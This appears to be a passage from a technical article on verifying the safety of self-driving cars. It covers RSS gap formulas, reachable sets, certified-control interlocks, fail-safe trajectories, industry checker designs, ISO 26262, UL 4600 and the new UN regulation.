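Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, based such rules on the legal duty of care in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). This duty requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They accept that no car can avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot escape another that swerves into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash.

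For one car following another, the rule is a minimum gap. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up for a moment before it responds and then brakes less hard:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

- *d* is the smallest safe gap between the two cars, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car.
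- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- *b* is the least deceleration that the rear car then applies.
- *B* is the greatest deceleration that the rear car expects of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be

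10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

Comparing the positions where the cars stop is enough if *B* is greater than *b*. If the front car is faster at first, the gap grows until the speeds match. After that, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. The formula already includes the distance this takes, so the rear car never hits the front car unless the front car reverses or brakes harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal safety theorems for this case and for two cars driving towards each other. In the second case both drivers have to brake, and with the figures above each car needs 54.35 metres, so they have to start braking while they are at least 108.7 metres apart.

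Making *B* infinite, as in the 2019 example where the car ahead might stop instantly, raises the following gap from 29.35 to 54.35 metres. For cars 5 metres long, this reduces the lane's capacity from about 2,100 cars an hour to 1,200. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as *B*, because these values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

### Which inputs depend on perception

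Jackson and colleagues suggest that certificates could include RSS rules, for example to avoid traffic crossing at a junction. The RSS formula is simple enough for a small interlock to evaluate, but several of its inputs are hard to certify.

| Input | Possible evidence | Does it depend on perception? |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own speed | Signed wheel-speed reading | No |
| Gap to the nearest surface ahead | Signed LiDAR points | Only to find the lane |
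| Speed of the vehicle ahead | Points from two scans, or radar | Yes, to match readings to one vehicle |
| Lane and direction of other vehicles | Map and lane certificate | Yes |
| Type of road user | Camera image | Yes |
| Response time and braking limits | Values fixed at design time | No |

An interlock could estimate the speed of the vehicle ahead from how far its surface moves between scans. If each measured distance could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres and the scans were 50 milliseconds apart, the estimate could be wrong by up to 1.2 metres per second.

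Matching points between the two scans is harder. Suppose the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary lorry 8 metres further on. An interlock that compared only the nearest points in each scan would calculate that the obstacle was moving away at 160 metres per second. If the perception software instead assigned the departing car's speed of 20 metres per second to the lorry, the formula would require only 29.35 metres, although the self-driving car needs 54.35.

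Radar avoids part of this problem because it measures directly how fast a surface is approaching or receding. It does not measure sideways speed, so it would provide little evidence about a pedestrian who is about to cross.

### Reachable sets

RSS considers one pair of road users at a time. A more general method computes *reachable sets*. A road user's reachable set for a given time contains every position they could occupy by then, given their present position and speed and limits on how they can move.

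For example, the table shows how far a car moving at 10 metres per second could have travelled if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at 5.

| Time | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Longest distance under a 50 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 12.5 m | 12.4 m |
| 2 s | 6.3 m | 30.0 m | 26.3 m |
| 3 s | 6.3 m | 52.5 m | 40.2 m |

After 3 seconds the car could be anywhere within a stretch of 46 metres, or 34 metres if it obeys the speed limit. Rules about lanes and driving direction narrow its possible positions further.

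A planned path is safe if, at every moment, the space the car will occupy does not overlap any other road user's reachable set. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, applied this test to an automated car as it drove at Carnegie Mellon University. Their reachable sets also allowed for sensor noise and disturbances.

Because the sets grow quickly, a long prediction can make almost any plan look dangerous. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) links this to passenger comfort, because the planner has to predict the traffic until the car has stopped, and a gentle stop takes longer. Stopping from 50 kilometres per hour takes 3.5 seconds at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which the paper chose as a compromise, and 7 seconds at half that deceleration.

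Testing whether regions overlap is simple geometry, so a small interlock could probably do it. It would be harder for the main controller to prove that it had included every road user. If its neural network missed a cyclist, the cyclist's reachable set would be missing too. For each area from which someone could reach the car's path, the certificate would have to either show that the area was empty or treat it as occupied. The MIT group does not attempt this in its certificates.

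### When braking is the wrong response

Jackson and colleagues defended braking after a failed check on the grounds that the car is then "driving blind". They later conceded that the action may be safe and a bug may only have spoiled the evidence for it. To support stopping anyway, they pointed out in 2021 that critical systems routinely stop when a runtime assertion fails.

The paper's own example of this practice is not reassuring. An operand error shut down the Ariane 5 rocket's inertial guidance system, which led to the rocket's loss. Certified Control notes that nobody can be certain whether the flight would have succeeded if the software had ignored the error. Stopping a car is usually much safer than shutting down a rocket's guidance, but it can still cause a crash.

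The paper's example is a truck approaching from behind. Suppose the car and the truck are both travelling at 20 metres per second, and the truck brakes at 4 metres per second squared after its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 40 metres, while the truck needs 80, so the truck must be at least 40 metres behind to avoid a collision. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a gap of about 14 metres is enough, but the car then needs 67 metres of clear road ahead.

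The optional sensor link in the 2019 design, which also appears in the patent application by Jackson and colleagues, would let the interlock check for such a truck. Using the link only for this purpose limits how much perception the interlock needs, but it must still distinguish a truck from spray or snow and estimate the truck's speed. If it mistakes spray for a truck, it may brake too gently to avoid something ahead.

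A simpler option would be for the interlock to set the braking force from the last accepted certificate. If that certificate showed 100 metres of clear road, a car travelling at 20 metres per second could stop within that distance by braking at just over 2 metres per second squared, allowing for a short delay. The interlock would not have to check for traffic behind the car, though it would still rely on nobody entering the road ahead.

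### Unneeded braking and the Cruise pullover

A fault in one part of a car's software can already cause unnecessary braking. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update. According to its recall report to NHTSA, a communication fault between two chips made the neural networks that process video less consistent. The networks then produced false speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger collision warnings and emergency braking.

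In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla cars, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. The complaints show that braking too readily can itself become a safety concern, but they cannot give a reliable rate, because many drivers never report an incident and some may misjudge what the car was reacting to.

Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping in the lane. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it directed the car out of the traffic lane instead of keeping it where it was. An engineering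 review by the consultancy Exponent found that the pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not track her.

Under certified control, the main controller would have needed a separate certificate for the pullover. If that certificate had failed the check, an interlock that could only brake would have kept the car still, which was the right response. But the existing LiDAR certificate could well have passed, because it covers almost none of the space close to the car. A certificate for moving off after a collision would need evidence about the space beside and beneath the car, which a roof-mounted LiDAR cannot provide.

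### Fail-safe trajectories

The main alternative is to plan the emergency response before the car needs it. In online verification, software checks each plan while the car is driving. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, require every accepted plan to end with a *fail-safe trajectory*, which is a verified way to reach and remain in a safe state. In each cycle:

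1. The ordinary planner proposes a path based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verification software computes the reachable sets of all the obstacles that the car has detected.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car can still escape, called the *time to react*.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the reachable sets. The trajectory might end with the car standing still in a permitted place.
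5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path, with the fail-safe trajectory as its ending. If it fails, the car keeps to the last accepted plan, including that plan's ending.

The safety argument is an induction. The car starts at a standstill and can safely stay there. Every accepted plan ends safely, so whenever a new check fails, the car already has a safe plan to follow.

The ending can involve steering as well as braking. In the experiments, the car could brake at 4 metres per second squared or steer with a sideways acceleration of up to 8, each after a delay of 0.3 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, it would need about 28 metres to stop. It could move sideways by a full lane, 3.5 metres, in

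√(2 × 3.5 / 8) + 0.3 ≈ 1.24 seconds

during which it would travel about 17 metres. Swerving can therefore start later, if the next lane is free. Below about 27 kilometres per hour, braking takes less distance.

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view, so perception stays in the trusted base. They also assume that others drive legally, although their prediction adjusts when someone breaks a rule. They criticise RSS for relying on common-sense behaviour that people may not follow, but their own guarantee has a similar weakness. If a driver illegally cuts in too close, the car may still crash, and the method then shows only that the other driver was at fault.

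### Tests on a BMW and in recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In the three experiments they describe in detail, each check took 13 to 26 milliseconds.

In one experiment, a malicious planner replaced the ordinary one. It chose random speeds, made the BMW weave from side to side, and accelerated towards a foam car without reacting to it. After 7 seconds, the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian.

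These runs show that a real car can follow the emergency plans even when the planner is badly faulty. They provide much less evidence about perception, because the researchers simulated the movements of the other road users.

To find out how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They then checked the driver's actions afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. The researchers examined each failure by hand:

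| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an existing safe plan | 14 | No |
| Vehicle drove off the mapped area | 7 | No |

The 54 unjustified failures are a small share of the checks and would have taken up about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that the method isn't overly conservative. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one route, and the car never acted on the failed checks, so the test doesn't show how a real intervention would have changed the traffic around the car.

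The 14 solver errors are the closest equivalent to a certified controller failing to prove that a safe action is safe, because in both cases the evidence exists but the software cannot supply it. Under the 2019 design the car would start braking at once, whereas Pek and Althoff's car continues with its last accepted plan and may recover before it reaches the plan's emergency ending.

Related work uses the same structure with planners that are harder to trust. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that did not account for other road users. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets to driving decisions made by a large language model. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to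 rule out plans that would break traffic rules, and their full reachable sets to rule out collisions. Its guarantee also holds only if other road users behave as assumed.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes driving behaviour must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. A separate verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory does not overlap the space that other road users could occupy in the worst case. This is close to certified control, because the untrusted component supplies the evidence and the verifier only checks it. But the verifier takes the positions of other road users from perception software.

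### Black-box Simplex and ModelPlex

Ordinary Simplex needs a high-assurance backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. Black-box Simplex, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues described in 2021, removes this requirement, and neither controller has to be correct. The backup controller supplies a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's next command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. A decision module predicts the result of the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module issues the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise it continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

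This applies the fail-safe principle without requiring a particular planning method. Designers can use a neural network for the emergency controller too, since a bad sequence fails the check. But the decision module has to correctly predict the system's motion during every cycle.

A proof about a car applies only if the real car and its surroundings behave like the mathematical model in the proof. ModelPlex, by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, checks this at runtime. It starts from a model that engineers have proved safe and derives conditions that test whether the model allows each decision and whether each observed change fits the model. If a condition fails, a fallback controller takes over.

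For example, the RSS calculation above assumed that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If its speed falls from 20 to 19 metres per second in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 10 metres per second squared, so the proof no longer applies. Such a test could also detect the icy road from the earlier example, where the brakes deliver only 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, but only once the car had started to brake, which might be too late.

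| Design | What the software checks | Response to a failed check | Is perception trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified control | Selected sensor evidence for an action | Brake or substitute another action | Largely not |
| Fail-safe trajectories | A plan with a safe ending | Follow the last accepted plan | Yes |
| Black-box Simplex | A command sequence with a safe ending | Follow the stored sequence | Yes |
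| ModelPlex | Agreement with a proven model | Use a fallback controller | Yes, for measured positions and speeds |

Certified control and fail-safe trajectories solve different parts of the problem, and a designer could combine them. The main controller would submit a complete plan with a safe ending and sensor evidence for the space the plan uses. The interlock would store the last accepted plan and follow it after a failed check. The interlock would be larger as a result, and it would still lack evidence about moving road users.

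### Evidence from several cycles

If the interlock relies on earlier certificates after a failed check, how long their evidence stays useful depends on what could have moved. If a certificate showed 100 metres of clear road, a car travelling at 20 metres per second could drive for another 3 seconds, or 60 metres, before it had to brake for a stationary obstacle just beyond that stretch. But a pedestrian standing at the edge of the lane could step into it immediately. Even if the certificate also covered a strip 1 metre wide on each side, a pedestrian moving at 2 metres per second would cross that strip in half a second.

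Older evidence could still help in snow. In the earlier illustration, about half of the rows in a LiDAR scan had too wide a gap, and a certificate with three rows passed only one time in nine. If snow affects each scan independently, then at 20 scans per second the chance that no certificate passes for a full second is (8/9)²⁰, or about 9%. If the controller could take each row from a different scan, it would need only five scans to bring the chance of failure down to the same 9%. The oldest evidence would then be about a quarter of a second old, and the car would travel 5 metres in that time, compared with 20 metres in a full second.

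Combining whole rows is also safer than combining individual points. A pedestrian who stays in the lane blocks the rows at their height in every scan, so the controller cannot hide the pedestrian by choosing among the scans. It could still miss someone who entered the lane within the last quarter of a second.

Jackson and colleagues expect that certificates could eventually include probabilistic judgements. Error rates would have to be very low, because the interlock checks so many certificates. At 20 checks per second, it makes 72,000 an hour, so wrongly rejecting one certificate in 10,000 would cause about seven unnecessary interventions an hour.

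Wrongful acceptance has to be far rarer, and combining sources of evidence helps only if their errors are independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one death per billion hours of driving. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing, because at least two independent systems detect each object. If two systems each failed in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures were independent, they would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of one system's failures had a cause that also disabled the other, such as heavy rain, they would fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, roughly 300 times as often. Successive scans from one LiDAR are likely to share many more errors, since a mirror that produces a false distance in one scan will probably do so again in the next.

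## Learned driving systems, safety standards and present use

Jackson and colleagues say the most fundamental assumption behind certified control is that a logical safety case can justify the design of the main controller. They write that this would have been uncontroversial before the recent advances in machine learning, because it seems reasonable to insist that designers explain why their systems work. End-to-end learning challenges the assumption because a single neural network connects the sensors to the controls, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. Jackson and colleagues consider this approach dangerous because the car may behave unpredictably in situations its training data did not cover.

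The safety claim does not require an assumption this strong. The rule for a single control cycle requires evidence for every action, whatever software proposed it, but does not require a justification of the controller's design. The assumption matters more for tolerance, because a designer who cannot explain how the controller makes decisions will also find it hard to show that its safe actions will usually come with acceptable evidence.

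### How far one network goes

"End-to-end" can describe how engineers train a system or what the system outputs. In end-to-end training, engineers adjust all parts of the system together to improve the final driving decision. A pure end-to-end system also goes straight from sensor data to a trajectory or steering command, without intermediate results that another program could check.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that is trained end to end but keeps intermediate results. One part combines camera, LiDAR and radar data and outputs a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Another part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane is physically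 clear. A decoder then uses the output of both parts to predict how other road users will move and to generate the car's trajectory. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Waymo's competitors Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, and Axios points out that the safety standards the company recommends would favour it, given its head start.

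Mobileye also rejects a single network. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, with the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety written by hand rather than learned. Mobileye objects to pure end-to-end learning partly because a network trained on human driving can learn common mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs. The LiDAR certificate would not prevent this, because the road beyond a stop sign is often clear and an interlock enforces only the rules in its specification.

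### What the industrial checkers trust

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate "validation layer" that checks every trajectory before the car follows it. The layer tests the trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks it if it breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer itself uses AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

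Even if the limits are simple, applying them requires knowing where the objects around the car are. In its 2025 account, Waymo says that the driving model's list of objects allows safety to be validated while the car is driving, and that the decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation". This suggests that the layer relies at least partly on the same perception whose errors it is meant to catch. If the model missed a pedestrian, both the trajectory and the check could be wrong. Like a certificate, the signals come from the component being checked, but they appear to be the network's conclusions rather than signed sensor readings. Neither account includes a proof, an error rate or an outside assessment of the layer. The insurance institute's crash comparison is independent evidence about the whole car, but it cannot show how much the layer contributed.

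Mobileye uses three systems. The Primary proposes a trajectory, the Guardian checks whether it is valid, and the Fallback has its own trajectory. The car follows the Primary's trajectory if it is valid and the Fallback's otherwise. Mobileye designed this arrangement for choices with more than two options, where three systems could give three different answers and leave no majority.

The combined result is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail:

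- If only the Primary fails, the Guardian rejects it and the car follows a correct Fallback.
- If only the Guardian fails, it rejects a correct Primary, but the Fallback is also correct.
- If only the Fallback fails, the car does not use it.

Presentation slides from Mobileye put the combined error of three systems on the order of *ε*², where *ε* is the highest failure probability of any one system. If each fails with probability *ε*, the probability that at least two fail is exactly 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³. With *ε* at 1 in 1,000, the combination fails about once in 333,000 decisions. These figures assume that the systems fail independently. If 1% of each system's failures had a cause that disabled all three, the combination would fail more than four times as often.

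The Guardian only has to judge a trajectory, which is easier than planning one, but it needs its own perception to do so. In Mobileye's simplest example, the camera is the Primary, radar the Guardian and LiDAR the Fallback. An advantage over certified control is that a fault in the Guardian alone cannot cause an unsafe action, whereas a fault in the interlock can. But the design's safety depends on measured failure rates and on the subsystems failing independently, both of which are hard to establish for rare failures.

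The chipmaker NVIDIA says that the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs its end-to-end network with a second driving system, a "classical safety stack" that runs in parallel and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. A classical stack uses a chain of separate programs for these tasks, though its sensing programs may still be neural networks. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory where customers can verify that they have integrated its safety products correctly. It says that ANAB, a US accreditation body, has accredited the laboratory. The accreditation is an outside judgement of the laboratory's competence, but NVIDIA owns the laboratory and makes the products it inspects.

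| Design | What the checker works from | Perception it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's validation layer | A trajectory and signals from the driving model | Apparently the driving model's, at least in part |
| Mobileye's Guardian | The Primary's output | Its own |
| NVIDIA's classical stack | A parallel analysis of the road | Its own |
| Certified control with LiDAR | An action and signed readings | None, once the lane's position is known |

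Jackson and colleagues say that the checks in their interlocks are not especially novel, and that the way the design organises them is what matters. The comparison with the three companies supports this. All three accept that a learned driver needs a second component, but that component either contains perception software or depends on someone else's.

### Certificates for a learned driver

A learned driver could still submit certificates if engineers added a separate program to gather the evidence. The network would output a trajectory as before, and the program would use it and the LiDAR scan to select points covering the space the car was about to enter. Richmond's snow filter and point selection could do much of this for driving straight ahead, because neither depends on why the network chose the trajectory. Her timings suggest that this would add little delay. The program would be outside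 the trusted base, so it could also contain neural networks.

The generator could also run a copy of the interlock's check before submitting anything. Suppose the network proposes speeding up to 25 metres per second. With braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car would need 62.5 metres to stop, but the LiDAR points show only 50 metres of clear road. The interlock would reject this proposal and brake. The generator could instead lower the target to

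√(2 × 5 × 50) ≈ 22.4 metres per second

which the evidence just supports. The passengers would notice a slightly slower car instead of an emergency stop. Engineers would have to test the network with this limit in place, since it would no longer be fully in control of its own plans.

A car without LiDAR cannot produce a LiDAR certificate, and Mobileye describes Tesla's approach as camera-only. The MIT group found no selection of camera pixels that would convincingly show a clear road. Radar might provide some evidence, but the group did not build a radar certificate.

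An explanation from the network cannot replace evidence that the interlock can check. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo, its family of driving models, as producing explainable decisions through step-by-step reasoning. One 10-billion-parameter version takes in video and outputs its reasoning, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. Such an explanation could help engineers investigate a mistake. But if the model's output is that the lane is clear, the interlock still has to verify this, and the output alone contains no evidence it can use.

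Jackson and colleagues see more promise in methods that identify which regions of an image influenced a network's conclusion. The controller could submit those regions as evidence, which would narrow the interlock's search. But a region can influence the network for the wrong reason. In the Tesla video, such a method would presumably have identified the strip of sunlight on the barrier as the source of the false lane line.

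For some good decisions, the main controller can provide no certificate. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The officer might wave the car across a solid line into the oncoming lane. No small program can verify what the gesture means, so an interlock that enforced the lane would stop the car from crossing. The designer could let the network override the interlock, but then the safety claim would not cover the manoeuvre.

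A compromise would be to certify only what physical evidence can support. At 2 metres per second, the car can stop in 0.4 metres, so the interlock could let it cross the line at that speed if LiDAR points showed that the next few metres were clear. The network would still have to judge whether the officer had stopped the oncoming traffic. This would need a new certificate, because the existing one covers almost none of the space that close to the car.

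### ASIL decomposition and the doer/checker pattern

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, has rules for dividing a safety requirement between a complex component and a simpler one. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could still avoid the harm. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). Failing to brake for a stationary lorry at speed, with no driver to intervene, would almost certainly be rated ASIL D.

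Developing a whole driving system to level D would be very expensive. *ASIL decomposition* allows engineers to implement the requirement twice, in two components that can have lower levels:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

Each component has to satisfy the original requirement on its own. The two also have to be independent enough that no single cause can disable both and a fault in one cannot spread to the other. When one component performs the function and the other guards against its failures, the standard recommends giving the guard the higher level, since it is usually smaller and simpler.

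Certified control fits the first pair in the table, with level D for the interlock and QM for the main controller. The LiDAR, the low-level controller and the brakes serve both components, so they stay at level D. The MIT group's camera prototype would have trouble meeting the independence condition, because its interlock and controller shared a kernel and a processor.

The interlock relies on the controller for its evidence. If the specification is sound, this does not compromise the independence needed for the requirement to brake for obstacles, because bad or missing evidence makes the car brake. But sudden braking on a motorway is also a hazard, with its own ASIL. A controller that fails to submit good certificates can cause such braking, and the interlock does nothing to prevent it. The controller's QM rating would therefore not hold for the requirement to avoid unnecessary sudden braking.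 The engineers would have to develop part of the controller more rigorously or make the interlock's response gentler.

*A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving* takes a related approach to trajectory planning. It proposes a lightweight, verifiable fail-safe that can comply with ISO 26262 without excessive redundancy.

ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, in which a component does not behave as its designers intended. A neural network that runs as designed but misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such shortcomings. The interlock can catch both kinds of failure in the controller, but it can have shortcomings of its own. If a valid certificate fails to show a leaning pole, the interlock has worked as specified, and neither a level D rating nor a proof of its code would have revealed the problem.

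Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the general pattern *doer/checker*. The doer performs the function, and the checker acts as an interlock that shuts the doer down when its output is unsafe. In certified control, the doer also prepares the evidence for the checker.

Many machines can be made safe by shutting down the main controller, but a moving car still has to steer. If a car brakes from 20 metres per second and goes straight ahead on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it is 1.6 metres off the lane's curve after 40 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide that started in the middle of a 12-foot lane would begin to leave the lane after about 30 metres. The replacement action therefore needs a steering path as well as a brake command. The interlock could keep the path from the last accepted certificate, provided that certificate included evidence of where the lane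 was.

### UL 4600 and the UN regulation

Neither decomposition nor a doer/checker pair shows that a car is safe as a whole. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. The standard requires an independently assessed safety case showing that the whole car is safe. It lists many hazards and common mistakes to consider in the safety case, including those of machine learning, but doesn't prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate.

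It also requires developers to monitor whether their assumptions hold once the product is in use. For certified control, one assumption might be that the brakes slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. The developers could count the stops in which the car slowed less quickly than this, and revise the interlock's stopping distances before a crash exposed the error. They could also track how often the interlock rejected certificates on clear roads.

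UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum approved the same requirements under two treaties with different legal effects. CTV News reports that the countries voting under the 1958 agreement backed the requirements unanimously, and that a vehicle produced in one country applying that agreement can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this mutual recognition. Each of those 13 countries still has to put the rules through its own process. An official of the responsible working party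 expected the framework to enter into force in January 2027.

The version under the 1958 agreement will be UN Regulation 185. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and report on the vehicles' performance after release. The safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

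During discussions in March, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on this safety case and on monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick calls the approach technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Manufacturers can therefore use a learned driver, an interlock, or both, as long as they can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

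### What an interlock's proof would add

A proof of the interlock's code would support one claim in such a safety case very strongly. The others need different evidence:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The interlock accepts only certificates that meet its specification | Proof of the code |
| Such a certificate shows that the covered space is clear | Geometry, with assumptions about the laser beams |
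| The covered space is all the space the car needs | Not yet established close to the car or among moving traffic |
| The sensors, clocks and brakes work as assumed | Measurements and component tests |
| The replacement action is safe | Analysis of following traffic and the road's shape |
| The car seldom brakes unnecessarily | Tests in simulation and on roads |

The table covers only collisions with obstacles. Driving also requires obeying traffic lights, giving way and responding to emergency vehicles, and the MIT group has no certificates for these tasks.

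The proof of the interlock would be especially useful for learned drivers because it does not depend on the main controller. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which it finds poor driving in its road data, retrains its models, and tests them before release. Each new network needs a fresh evaluation, but the proof would remain valid as long as the interlock and its specification stayed the same. Only the claim about unnecessary braking would need new tests, since a new network might propose actions that are harder to certify. Keeping the proof when the network changes is probably the strongest reason to consider certified control for cars with learned drivers, though this benefit applies only to the hazards that the certificates cover.

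### Prototypes and the patent

The published evidence for certified control comes from prototype interlocks that the MIT group tested on a model car, on recorded driving and in simulation. In April 2022, when MIT CSAIL last updated its project page, the group was still moving its interlock programs into the CARLA simulator. Waymo and Mobileye do not mention signed sensor evidence when they describe their checkers, so neither checker amounts to a commercial version of certified control.

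The US patent office granted patent 11,745,732 to the Toyota Research Institute and MIT on 5 September 2023, with Jackson and colleagues as the inventors. If the owners pay the maintenance fees, the patent would normally last until November 2039, 20 years after the full application. The first fee is due three and a half years after the grant, in March 2027, so the patent cannot yet have lapsed for non-payment.

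The main claim in the patent application by Jackson and colleagues covered the basic scheme of certified control without specifying LiDAR, and signed evidence appeared only in a narrower claim. Patent offices often narrow broad claims before granting them, but a carmaker that wanted to use certified control in the United States would have to consider whether it needed a licence.
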